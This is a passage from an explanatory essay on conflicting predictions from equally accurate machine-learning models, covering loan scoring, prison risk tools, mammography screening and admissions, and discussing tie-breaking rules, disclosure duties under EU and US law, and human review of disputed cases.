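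The rule can't work when there are too few places. Jain and colleagues argue that when more people qualify than there are places, many different selections can be equally good. The rule would give a place to everyone whom any good model selects. Suppose a hospital programme has room for 25 of every 100 patients, and two equally good models each select 25, with only 15 patients in common. The rule would then require 35 places.

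The hospital could instead rank patients by their most favourable scores, but this would reward people for having conflicting scores. Under the same method, the loan applicant would rank above someone with five scores of 0.60, even though the other person's mean score is 0.11 higher. A lottery among people with similar claims avoids this problem.

A lender with no quota can follow the rule, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults, or other borrowers do through higher interest rates. The new borrowers may suffer too. Sokol and colleagues assume that everyone prefers the same outcome, but a person who is going to default may be better off without the loan.

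In criminal justice, potential victims bear some of the risk of using the most favourable score. If an ad hoc choice between equally good models entitles a prisoner to the lowest risk score, it is unclear why it doesn't entitle a potential victim to have the highest one used. Since the models are equally accurate, the original argument needs an independent reason to put the prisoner first.

### Punishment and assistance

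Singh and Castillo justify using the most favourable score by *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should favour the accused. They argue that a punitive decision harms the individual if the institution overestimates the risk, so the institution should bear the consequences of its own uncertainty. Spanish law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour when release approaches, which they take as an acknowledgement of doubt. They add that prisoners usually can't see how a model works, let alone find an equally good one that rates them as lower risk. Using the lowest risk score in effect gives prisoners the result of a successful appeal without their having to make one.

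*Favor rei* applies to predictions only by analogy. It mainly protects people from punishment for crimes that the state hasn't proved, but a prisoner who applies for parole has already been convicted. The analogy is strongest when a high score would keep someone in prison longer, and weaker when it would only mean closer supervision after release.

Whether the policy is justified also depends on how one weighs the errors. In the Catalan test, it spared about 2.6 people a wrong label for each additional reoffender it missed. That exchange is acceptable only if a missed reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong label. It is acceptable under Blackstone's ratio, which holds that harm to an innocent person is the much worse error.

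In an assistive decision, a high score may be the favourable one. RisCanvi follows a theory of rehabilitation that calls for more intensive programmes for people at higher risk. The lowest score could therefore improve a prisoner's chance of parole but reduce their chance of getting help. A prison could use the lowest score for parole and the highest for rehabilitation if it had enough programme places. Singh and Castillo would prefer to base rehabilitation on different models that predict which programmes would reduce a person's risk.

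### Taking the most cautious score

The opposite rule uses the least favourable score. It would give the loan applicant a score of 0.27, and the lender would approve only people whom all five models favoured. Mortgage lenders already do something similar when they use the lower of a borrower's two credit scores.

Medical screening offers a better case for caution. In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, examined 99,013 screenings in a region that recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist saw something suspicious. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancer diagnoses and 530 false alarms.

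The second readers raised about six and a half false alarms for each additional cancer they found, compared with fewer than four for the first readers. Coolen and colleagues still favour using two readers. A recall leads only to more tests, and 69% of the women whom the second readers added needed imaging but no biopsy. The recalled woman bears the burden but may also benefit, so the cautious rule doesn't sacrifice her interests to someone else's. It can still harm her, because some small cancers would never have caused problems, and treating them does no good. The invasive cancers that only the second readers caught were more often of the least aggressive grade (59%, against 40% for the first readers).

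The cautious rule becomes stricter with each added reader, just as the most-favourable rule becomes more lenient with each added model. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, compared combinations of readers on 106,093 mammograms. A single radiologist would have referred 1.24% of women and caught 63.9% of cancers. If two radiologists and two radiographers had read each mammogram, and women had been referred whenever any reader was suspicious, the figures would have been 2.04% and 76.9%. That is eight more referrals and about one more cancer found for every 1,000 women.

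Some screening units discuss disputed cases instead of recalling everyone. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 such cases from one unit over two years. The cautious rule would have recalled all 815 women. After discussion, the unit recalled 312 and found 40 cancers. The other 503 women avoided a recall, but any cancer among them could go unnoticed for longer.

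## What should be disclosed, and to whom?

A lender can also give the loan applicant the decision its usual method produces and disclose that its models conflict. Someone other than the developer then knows that two of the five models would have led to refusal and three to approval. How much this helps depends on who finds out and what they can do about it.

### What a lender could report

Three figures describe the applicant's position fairly well. The scores range from 0.27 to 0.62. Two of the five models lead to refusal, which makes the conflict ratio 0.4. The third figure is the share of all applicants in a similar position, for which Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a measure called δ-ambiguity:

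δ-ambiguity = (people whose conflict ratio is above δ) ÷ (all people)

If δ is 0, this is ordinary ambiguity. With five models, the conflict ratio can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so setting δ at 0.2 would count everyone whose predictions split three to two, including this applicant, but not people for whom only one model differs from the rest.

The range and the count together are more informative than either is alone. The range would be the same if four of the models gave 0.27 and only one gave 0.62, and the count would not change if both unfavourable scores were 0.49. The lender should also report the threshold, because nobody can tell from the range alone whether the conflict affects the decision.

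The models were trained on similar records and may make the same mistakes, so the applicant's true chance of repaying could lie outside the range. Neither figure is therefore a margin of error for that chance.

| Audience | What the lender could report | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own staff | All five scores, the threshold and the conflict ratio for each applicant | Delay an automatic refusal and ask for more evidence |
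| The applicant | The range, the count, the threshold and the main reasons for the decision | Contest the refusal, improve their record or try another lender |
| The regulator | The models, the method of training them, the tolerance and conflict ratios by group | Repeat the calculation and check whether some groups face more conflict |
| The public | The share of applicants above a stated δ, and how the lender calculated it | Compare lenders, if they all use the same method |

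Only the lender's staff can use the information before the decision takes effect. They could also use it to anticipate complaints, because applicants with high conflict ratios are the most likely to get a different decision when the lender next retrains its model.

That instability matters to applicants too. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that when good models conflict about a job applicant, the applicant can't tell from past results which applications deserve more effort. Even if applicants improve their chances under the current model, the next update may undo the improvement. For example, a lender using the model that gives 0.44 might tell the loan applicant how to gain the missing 0.06, but the same change might not be enough under the model that gives 0.27. An applicant who knew the range of scores could aim for a larger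 improvement or decide that the effort wasn't worthwhile.

A regulator would want the figures broken down by group. Ganesh and colleagues argue that under Canadian anti-discrimination law, exposing a protected group to more arbitrariness in hiring can count as an adverse impact, and so as a discriminatory practice. An audit that compared only approval rates could miss this, because two groups can have the same approval rate even if the models conflict on far more cases in one of them.

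Individual scores are private, so the public can see only totals. Totals could still show whether models conflict for one applicant in a hundred or one in three. But unless all lenders measure conflict in the same way, a lender that checks for it thoroughly would appear worse than one that barely checks.

### Performance for "specific persons" under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. One example on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is credit scoring that denies people a loan. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it, and a lender that builds its own models is both.

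Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting conflicts between models' scores could help providers comply with the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy. When the European Commission asked for technical standards, it explained that accuracy means a system's capability to perform its task, and that statistical accuracy is only one way to measure this. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that the Act's accuracy requirement is about performance in a broad sense, which depends on what the system is for.

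Under Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act, the provider's technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers similar information "when appropriate." Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models conflict sharply about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, however accurate they are overall. The conflict ratio therefore measures performance for an individual.

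A provider usually can't know who will apply to its customers, so Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that it supply a tool for deployers to calculate a conflict ratio for everyone they assess. They recommend that deployers not rely on the system alone when the ratio is high, though they acknowledge this goes beyond deployers' current obligations.

None of these articles applies to credit scoring yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

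The rules will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that starts using its model before December 2027 could avoid the requirements for years, because retraining the same kind of model on newer loans may not count as a significant change.

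The Omnibus may make it easier to measure conflict by group. For example, a lender needs data on ethnicity, which European law normally protects, to find out whether conflict affects an ethnic minority more. The amended Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of those systems to do this. A lender would still have to show that unequal conflict counts as bias under the Act.

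### Objections to this reading of the Act

The main objection rests on words that Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out when they quote the Act. Both passages refer to "specific persons or groups of persons." A provider could argue that the "or" lets it comply by reporting accuracy only for groups, such as self-employed people or borrowers under 25. Group accuracy is also easier to report, because a group has an observable error rate and a person who applies once doesn't. Frohnapfel and colleagues could reply that if the Act covered only groups, it wouldn't need to mention specific persons. That is reasonable, but it shows only that individual reporting is possible, not that every provider has to do it.

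The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 weaken the duty further. Frohnapfel and colleagues are inconsistent about its strength. In their summary, they say that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific individuals, but in their detailed analysis they say that such reports "might" or "can" be part of the information. They also note that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals, and no court has yet interpreted these provisions.

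Another objection is that the conflict ratio doesn't measure accuracy. It compares models' predictions with each other rather than with outcomes, and models can agree about someone and all be wrong, as the networks often were on chest X-rays. The four models that the lender doesn't use are also not part of the deployed system, so a provider could say that these models' predictions show how uncertain the training process is, but not how well the deployed system performs.

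Another provision of Article 13 may be a better legal basis for disclosure. It requires providers, where applicable, to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A loan officer would interpret a score of 0.54 differently after learning that equally accurate models gave 0.44 and 0.27. This argument doesn't require treating conflict between models as a kind of accuracy, though the provider could still dispute whether the information is necessary.

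Technical standards may settle much of this in practice, because the Act presumes that systems that follow them comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on how providers manage quality, with the others still in development. Frohnapfel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the standards will cover individual performance. Until they do, conflict ratios are at most one possible way to comply.

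### Conflict that a fixed dataset hides

A lender that wants to report conflict has to find it first. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested several ways of doing so on census survey data from California, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job. For each method they trained 253 decision trees, always varying the trees' settings in the same way. They changed only the data that the trees learned from:

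- every tree learned from the same 7,000 records
- each tree learned from its own random resample of those records
- each tree learned from the 7,000 records with small random errors added
- each tree learned from 12 of the 13 recorded features
- each tree learned from 7,000 entirely new records.

Training every tree on the same records revealed the fewest people with any conflicting predictions and the fewest with a conflict ratio above 0.4. It had also revealed the least conflict in the artificial dataset. Leaving out one feature revealed somewhat more conflict, and the other methods revealed considerably more. A lender that varied only its models' settings could therefore honestly report that its predictions are stable, even though a slightly different sample of past borrowers would have changed many of them.

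Even more people had a conflict ratio above 0.4 with resampling than with training on entirely new records. This is probably partly because the resamples were smaller, at 2,800 or 4,200 draws from the 7,000 records, which gave each tree less information. Resampling can therefore exaggerate conflict as well as reveal it.

The tolerance in this experiment was also generous. The best tree was right about 77.6% of the time, and the set included any tree within ten percentage points of that. Few lenders would regard a model that is right 68% of the time as equally good. But Frohnapfel and colleagues got similar results with a tolerance of two points when they used neural networks and a more accurate method that combines many trees. They also compared resampling the data with keeping it fixed, for five types of model on a range of other datasets, and resampling revealed more conflict in nearly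 every case.

The amount of conflict levelled off after relatively few models. If about 40% of all the models a lender might train would refuse an applicant, a sample of 200 randomly trained models would give an estimate within about seven percentage points of that share 95% of the time. This is far more precise than an estimate from five models, and training 200 takes little compute for the small models that many lenders use.

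A conflict ratio from ordinary retraining is only an approximation. For small decision trees, the researchers could compare it with the ratio from the complete set of good models. Retraining overstated the share of people with high conflict in the COMPAS and student dropout data, and understated it in a European social survey. They don't find this surprising, because the complete set gives equal weight to trees that normal training would rarely produce.

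### What a refused applicant can find out now

European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the company had assessed her, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

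The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The customer's two conflicting results look similar to the loan applicant's scores of 0.62 and 0.27. The court said that the customer's right would cover an explanation of the difference between her results, if the national court found that they differed. But the company's duty was to explain how it had reached the result that the operator actually used. The ruling does not require a lender to train other models or to say what they would have predicted.

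If a lender averages five models' scores, takes a vote among them or draws one at random, all five models are part of the procedure it actually applied, and an explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete. The ruling therefore probably covers all five in those cases, but only one if the lender picked it in advance and never used the rest.

The applicant might also be able to get the unused scores through the right of access, which also covers personal data. The court noted that this can include data a company generates about someone. If the lender ran all five models on the applicant and kept the results, the applicant could argue that the four unused scores are personal data. The court didn't decide this question. If the argument succeeded, lenders would have a reason not to calculate the other scores, unless the law also required them to check for conflict.

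A lender can't refuse to explain simply by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Lenders could disclose conflicting scores the same way, giving the authority the models and the applicant only the range and the count.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone. The deployer has to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken." This explanation, too, is about the system the deployer used. People probably can't rely on this right for credit decisions before December 2027, because the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until then.

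Two American disclosure requirements are similarly limited to models that the lender used. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must describe factors it actually considered or scored. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose that score and the range of possible scores under the model it used. This range is the model's scale, such as 300 to 850, not the spread of one person's scores across several models.

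### How a lender could understate the conflict

A lender that trains fewer models will usually find less conflict. If the lender had trained only two of the five models, chosen at random, there would be a 40% chance that they agreed on the applicant's decision, and their scores would differ by 0.17 on average. With three models, the chance of agreement would be only 10% and the average range would be 0.25, compared with 0.35 for all five. A lender that reported only the three models that favour approval would give a range of 0.54 to 0.62 and a conflict ratio of 0.

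An honest search creates the opposite problem. Adding models can widen the range of scores but not narrow it, so the most thorough lender will tend to report the widest range. One solution is to report the range that contains the middle 90% of scores, which, like the conflict ratio, stabilises as the number of models grows.

Changing the tolerance can have an even larger effect, as it did in the breast cancer data of Watson-Daniels and colleagues. Each report should therefore include the number of models, their types, the tolerance and the method of varying the data. An auditor could then retrain a sample of models by the stated method and compare the results. Ideally, a regulator or a technical standard would set these choices in advance, because otherwise a lender could try several methods and report the one that showed the least conflict.

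For some systems, training many models is impractical. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose customers include more than a third of the Fortune 100. It assesses candidates' written answers and video interviews with models that are expensive to train. They add that a company that can afford to train many models may still be unable to afford a second dataset. All its models then share whatever is arbitrary about the one dataset, and retraining on it will not reveal this.

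### Checking consistency with only a few models

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, offer a partial solution for expensive models. Their method uses a small ensemble to give each case a consistency score. The score combines the margin, which is how far the ensemble's prediction is from the decision threshold, with local variability, which is how much small random changes to each model's internal representation of the case shift its prediction. A case scores high if its prediction is far from the threshold and hardly shifts. The system sends cases with low scores to an expert.

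The loan applicant would probably get a low score, because the mean of 0.49 is almost exactly at the threshold. A lender that checked only one model could easily miss this. The 0.27 from one model is further from the threshold than any of the other results, so on its own it would make the refusal look like the safest decision of the five.

Banerjee and colleagues compare the small ensemble with an ideal one that averages over the whole set of good models. They prove that someone with a high consistency score under the ideal ensemble will very probably have a high score under the small one too. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the numbers of models and random changes increase. The proof assumes that the models respond fairly smoothly to small changes.

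They tested the method on language tasks and on tables of data, using fine-tuned language models for the tables. An ensemble let far fewer wrong predictions go unchecked than a single model did, and it sent only moderately more cases to experts. Fairly small ensembles did nearly as well as the full set.

The method is better suited to internal checks and audits than to informing applicants. It requires access to the models' internal representations, and a consistency score is much harder to explain than "two of our five models would have refused."

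### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Lenders may worry that disclosing conflicting scores would make people distrust them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a fact containing a number, while others were also told that the number was uncertain. Those who were told noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range. This offers some support for giving the applicant the figures 0.27 and 0.62 instead of just saying that the result is "uncertain."

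People may react less well to conflicting estimates than to vague ones. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared two sources that gave the same vague estimate with two that gave precise but conflicting ones. The information was equivalent overall, but people generally preferred the sources that agreed and found the conflicting ones less credible. An applicant might therefore trust a lender more if it reported a single range than if it said that its models disagreed. That would give the lender a reason to report only the range, but the applicant then wouldn't learn that most of the models favoured approval.

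Neither study involved people whose own applications were being decided. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to care about the explanation than someone reading a news story about unemployment, and may well react more strongly.

### Disclosure without a right of appeal

A refused applicant who learns that three of the five models favoured approval can sometimes act on that information under European data protection law. If a company makes a decision entirely by computer because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice described the right to an explanation mainly as a way to use these rights effectively. An applicant who knew the count could argue that the refusal depended on which model the lender chose, which is a more specific complaint than that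 the computer was wrong.

American credit law lets people dispute incorrect records but gives them no comparable general right to contest a refusal. An applicant whose record is correct can use the information only to look for another lender. That may be worthwhile, since a three-to-two split suggests that a lender with a different model could well approve the loan, but it won't help if the other lenders use the same model.

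Where applicants have no right of appeal, disclosing conflicting scores to the lender's staff and the regulator is likely to achieve more than disclosing them to the applicant. The lender can reconsider a case with conflicting scores before refusing it, which also helps people who would never have complained. A regulator can require lenders to do this for everyone above a certain conflict ratio.

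An appeal has to involve something besides the original model. If the lender used the model that gives 0.44 and reviews the refusal by rerunning that model on the same record, the applicant will get 0.44 again.

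## Should disputed cases go to a human?

A lender can have someone look at a disputed application before refusing it, so that the applicant doesn't have to appeal. The usual procedure is for the system to decide the cases its models agree on and refer the rest:

1. The system runs all the models on the application.
2. If the models agree by at least a set margin, the system carries out their decision.
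3. If they don't, the system holds the application and sends it to a loan officer.
4. The officer reads the file, asks for more evidence if necessary, and decides.

The lender has to set the margin. If it required at least four of its five models to agree, it would refer the loan applicant, whose models split three to two. Ensembles that abstain use a statistical test or a minimum level of self-consistency, but this only determines which cases the system won't decide. Whether referral improves decisions depends on the people who get those cases:

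change in overall error rate = share of cases referred × (officers' error rate on them − models' error rate on them)

Suppose a lender refers 20% of applications to loan officers, and a majority vote of its models would get 40% of them wrong. This is close to the error rate Cooper and colleagues found in census data for the people on whom their ensemble abstained. The lender's overall error rate falls by one percentage point if the officers get 35% of these cases wrong, and rises by one point if they get 45% wrong. The system's own error rate falls either way, because it no longer decides the hardest cases, so the lender also has to track the officers' results.

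Officers are most likely to outperform the models if they can get information the models lack, such as a letter from the applicant's new employer. Referral can't help when all the models make the same mistake, because they then agree and the case never reaches an officer.

### What people say they prefer

For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 358 adults in the United States how organisations should settle conflicts between models. The researchers chose eight tasks after a preliminary survey in which 199 people rated 18 situations. Four of the tasks had high stakes: offering patients a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation, detecting tumours and selecting people for tax audits. The other four were upgrading airline passengers, rebooking them from an overfull flight, giving customers early access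 to a shopping app and deleting fake reviews. Half of the tasks involved a reward and half a punishment. Loan approval was among the 18 situations but not the final eight.

Each participant considered one task. They first learned that equally good models can make different mistakes, and answered a question to check their understanding. They then used four seven-point scales to rate how good and how fair a proposed AI system's decisions would be, how appropriate it was to use the system, and how comfortable they would be with it. The researchers then told them that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but made some different decisions, and asked for the ratings again.

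Learning about the conflict did not lower the overall ratings. Ratings of the decisions fell by 0.12 points on average, while ratings of whether to use the system rose by 0.13. Both changes are tiny, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise is puzzling, but participants may have been assuming that a human would settle disagreements. Just before the second set of ratings, they had written down how they would settle them, and most suggested a human.

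In the last part, each participant made eight choices between two randomly selected ways of settling a conflict. Some options came with a small cost, such as $5 more for an airline ticket. A share of 50% in the table means participants chose an option as often as its alternatives. The middle four figures are approximate because they come from reported differences between options.

| When the two models disagree | Share of comparisons in which participants chose it |
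|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model and use its decision | about 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 27.9% |

Even before they saw these options, 244 of the 358 participants had suggested a human. For tumour detection, 38 of 45 did, but for flight upgrades only 22 of 46 did.

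In the pairwise choices, support for a human expert was about 10 percentage points higher in high-stakes tasks than in low-stakes ones, and support for the unfavourable outcome was about 17 points lower. Support for choosing at random was about 8 points lower in high-stakes tasks, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Participants were more willing to give someone the favourable outcome in reward tasks than in punishment tasks. The paper reports a difference of 1.6 points, but its standard error and test statistic imply about 16. Random choice was also 11 points more popular for rewards, and the unfavourable outcome was 18 points more popular for punishments.

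Participants usually preferred options that added no extra burden. But the burden made no significant difference to their preferences for tumour detection, care plans or job probation, where it was 15 minutes of waiting or a little more paperwork. This is some evidence that people will accept inconvenience to get an important decision right, though a referred loan application might be delayed by much more than 15 minutes.

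The survey has several limits. The situations were hypothetical, the participants were all American, and none of them learned that a decision about them depended on the choice of model. The description of the AI system may also have favoured the human option. Participants read that an organisation had compared the system with human experts to check it, and that the two agreed most of the time. This comparison treats the experts' judgement as correct, so asking an expert sounds like looking up the right answer. The descriptions didn't mention that experts might disagree with each other.

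### Why chance is unpopular

The low support for random choice conflicts with the philosophical case for lotteries. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people accept an ordinary lottery but expect machine learning to find the best answer, which makes a draw seem crude. They didn't test this, and they call for more research on the reasons.

The choice of tasks may be part of the explanation. In Broome's theory, fairness requires a lottery when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it. Several of the tasks had no fixed limit. For example, a hospital can run more tests on every patient whom either model flags, and a website can keep both disputed reviews. Ten participants suggested chance in their own words, most often for flight upgrades, where seats are limited. Ten answers are too few to prove much, but they suggest that people object less to lotteries in the cases where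 philosophers recommend them.

It is harder to explain why people preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random, because someone facing a single decision can't predict the outcome either way. Meyer and colleagues think participants may have imagined dealing with the system repeatedly, or may have valued the predictability and accountability of a fixed model. The survey also didn't ask them to consider what happens when every employer or lender uses the same model, which is when independent draws help most.

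Singh and Castillo cite this unpopularity as a drawback of random draws. An organisation that needs public trust has reason to take it seriously, but unpopularity doesn't show that a draw is unfair, just as the popularity of human experts doesn't show that their decisions are right.

### An experiment in college admissions

Human review protects people from an arbitrary choice of model only if the reviewers don't simply follow whichever score they see. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether reviewers do so at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted a score to help its admissions officers decide which applications needed attention.

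The researchers trained two models on past decisions to estimate an applicant's chance of admission. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. They were similarly accurate on that year's early applications, scoring 80.9 and 82.0 on a measure of ranking where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

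Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, the decile in which a model placed the applicant. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which of the two models' scores to display, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. Both scores were defensible, so this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing some applicants' scores as worse than they were. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

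Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the choice of score affected admissions. They measured only the final decision, not the ratings that officers gave along the way, so the score could have influenced how officers judged an application without changing the result.

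The findings don't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. With an admission rate of 4%, an increase of 1.1 percentage points would raise someone's chance by more than a quarter. The results also varied with the size of the conflict. When the scores were three points apart, the university admitted 4.0% of applicants whose higher score was displayed and 1.6% of the others. When they were five points apart, the figures were 0.4% and 4.7%. (The paper gives some of the differences in this breakdown the wrong sign.) A real effect would be unlikely to reverse as the gap grew, so this variation is probably due to chance.

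Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall result. The officers may have given the score little weight, in which case their review protected applicants from an arbitrary model but also made the model nearly useless. Or they may have taken the score seriously but ignored small differences, which would be a sensible way to use it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

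The setting also made independent judgement easier than it would be in many organisations. The officers were experienced and could read recommendation letters that the models didn't use, and the university didn't admit or reject anyone on the score alone. A loan officer with ten minutes and only the facts the models used is more likely to rely on the score.

Other studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. In a trial of another risk tool, showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. In another study, people who monitored automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

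The admissions experiment is therefore good evidence that human review can keep an arbitrary score from determining the outcome. It doesn't show that the officers decided better than the models, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer against which to check their decisions.

### One score, the average or the whole range

An officer who sees only one score for the loan applicant might see anything from 0.27 to 0.62. The average, 0.49, doesn't depend on which model the lender selected, but it looks like an ordinary near miss. The full range and the three-to-two split between the models show that there is a real conflict, but the officer still has to work out what to do about it.

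People don't always handle conflicting model predictions well. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran experiments in Japan with 348 participants, 260 of whom received advice from one, three or five models. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each model was a decision tree that was right about exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants made their own prediction, read the models' predictions and reasons, and then made a final decision.

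In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three models than from one. Their final accuracy on incomes, for example, was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one. Five models brought no significant improvement over one. When the five models split four to one, people's accuracy rose after reading the advice, but it didn't change significantly in any task when the models split three to two, as they did for the loan applicant. A three-to-two split also lowered people's confidence in the income and reoffending tasks, which is a reasonable reaction to conflicting evidence.

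When participants were right about someone's income and all five models were wrong, they kept their own answer only about 20% of the time. They kept it 68% of the time when the models split three to two and the majority was wrong. Showing a dissenting model therefore makes people less likely to follow a mistaken majority, even when it doesn't make them more accurate overall.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, found something similar when they showed people the reasons for a second model's opposite prediction. Their 178 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The two models disagreed about all 20 reviews, so the task resembled the queue of cases a referral system would produce. The main model was wrong about eight. Participants who also saw the second model's prediction and reasons followed the main model's mistakes less often, and their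 accuracy didn't fall significantly. They also reported less trust in the models.

If participants' accuracy really stayed the same, however, they must also have rejected more of the main model's correct predictions. Seeing a second model disagree made them rely less on the main model, but didn't make them better at telling when it was wrong. Seeing evidence for both sides from a single model reduced overreliance less than seeing a second model disagree, so the effect probably didn't come just from having more to read.

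Another option is to hide the scores in disputed cases. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues compare this with showing an uncertain prediction beside a yellow warning flag. They point out that hiding a prediction discards information that could still help. But a cautious loan officer might treat a flag as a reason to refuse someone the model favoured, or get used to the flags and ignore them. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, it required written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that those warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and the score still anchors their judgement.

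None of these experiments directly compared one score, an average and a range, but they suggest how to divide the work between the lender and the officer. Tsuchiya and Baba note that a simple average or vote usually beats people who choose among several opinions, so the lender should combine the scores instead of leaving this to the officer. It can then show the officer the average, the range and the count, with the main reasons for the highest and lowest scores. The officer could form a first view before seeing any of this, as the participants in Japan did, and then use the conflict to decide what to investigate. If the score of 0.27 depends on a short work history, for example, the officer can ask about earlier jobs.

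### Inconsistent reviewers

When a disputed case goes to a human, the decision can still depend on who reviews it. The Dutch radiologists who read the same mammograms separately often disagreed about whom to recall. If 60% of a lender's officers would approve the loan applicant and 40% would refuse, two people with identical records who went to different officers would get different decisions 48% of the time. The rate would be the same if the lender randomly picked one of its five models for each person.

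Referring a case to an officer is in some ways worse than a random draw. Nobody knows the odds in advance, an auditor has no random number to check, and the officer's mood or prejudice can affect the result. The advantage of referral is that an officer can gather evidence, listen to the applicant and give reasons. If officers do none of these things, the lender is in effect running an expensive, undisclosed lottery.

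Giving all the officers the same scores may not make their decisions consistent. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes how people differ in the way they accept or reject contradictory advice, partly because their confidence in their own judgement differs. *(De)Noise* (2024) observes that little earlier research had considered how algorithmic aids affect consistency between people, rather than accuracy. A lender can measure consistency by having two officers separately decide a sample of disputed cases. If the officers disagree about as often as the models do, the lender needs clearer guidelines or better evidence.

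When officers at different lenders judge the same applicant differently, an applicant refused by one lender may still be accepted by another. The same variation within one lender is harder to defend, because it treats that lender's applicants unequally.

### Workload, delay and refusal by default

The amount of review work depends on how often the models conflict. With 20 models, the ensembles of Black, Leino and Fredrikson abstained on 2.3% of people in the Taiwanese credit data and 16.5% in the German credit data. If a lender had 10,000 applications and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 115 hours at the first rate and 825 hours at the second. One of Cooper and colleagues' methods abstained on almost half of the defendants in the COMPAS data, and referral would leave all of those cases to people.

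Meyer and colleagues suggest first using an ensemble to reduce the number of conflicts, then referring only the cases that remain unclear. This would make little difference for the loan applicant, whose average score of 0.49 is very close to the threshold. If most cases remain in dispute, they suggest that an organisation might do better to replace the models with published guidelines that people can understand. A lender could also refer only cases in which new evidence might change the decision, which would use its officers' time better than referring every conflict.

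Reviewers with too many cases may just approve or refuse whatever the system passes to them. A referral can also amount to a refusal. Meyer and colleagues point out that often nothing happens after a system abstains, and in those cases abstaining on a loan application is effectively a denial. Even if a reviewer does approve the loan, an approval next week doesn't help an applicant who needs the money by Friday to complete a house purchase.

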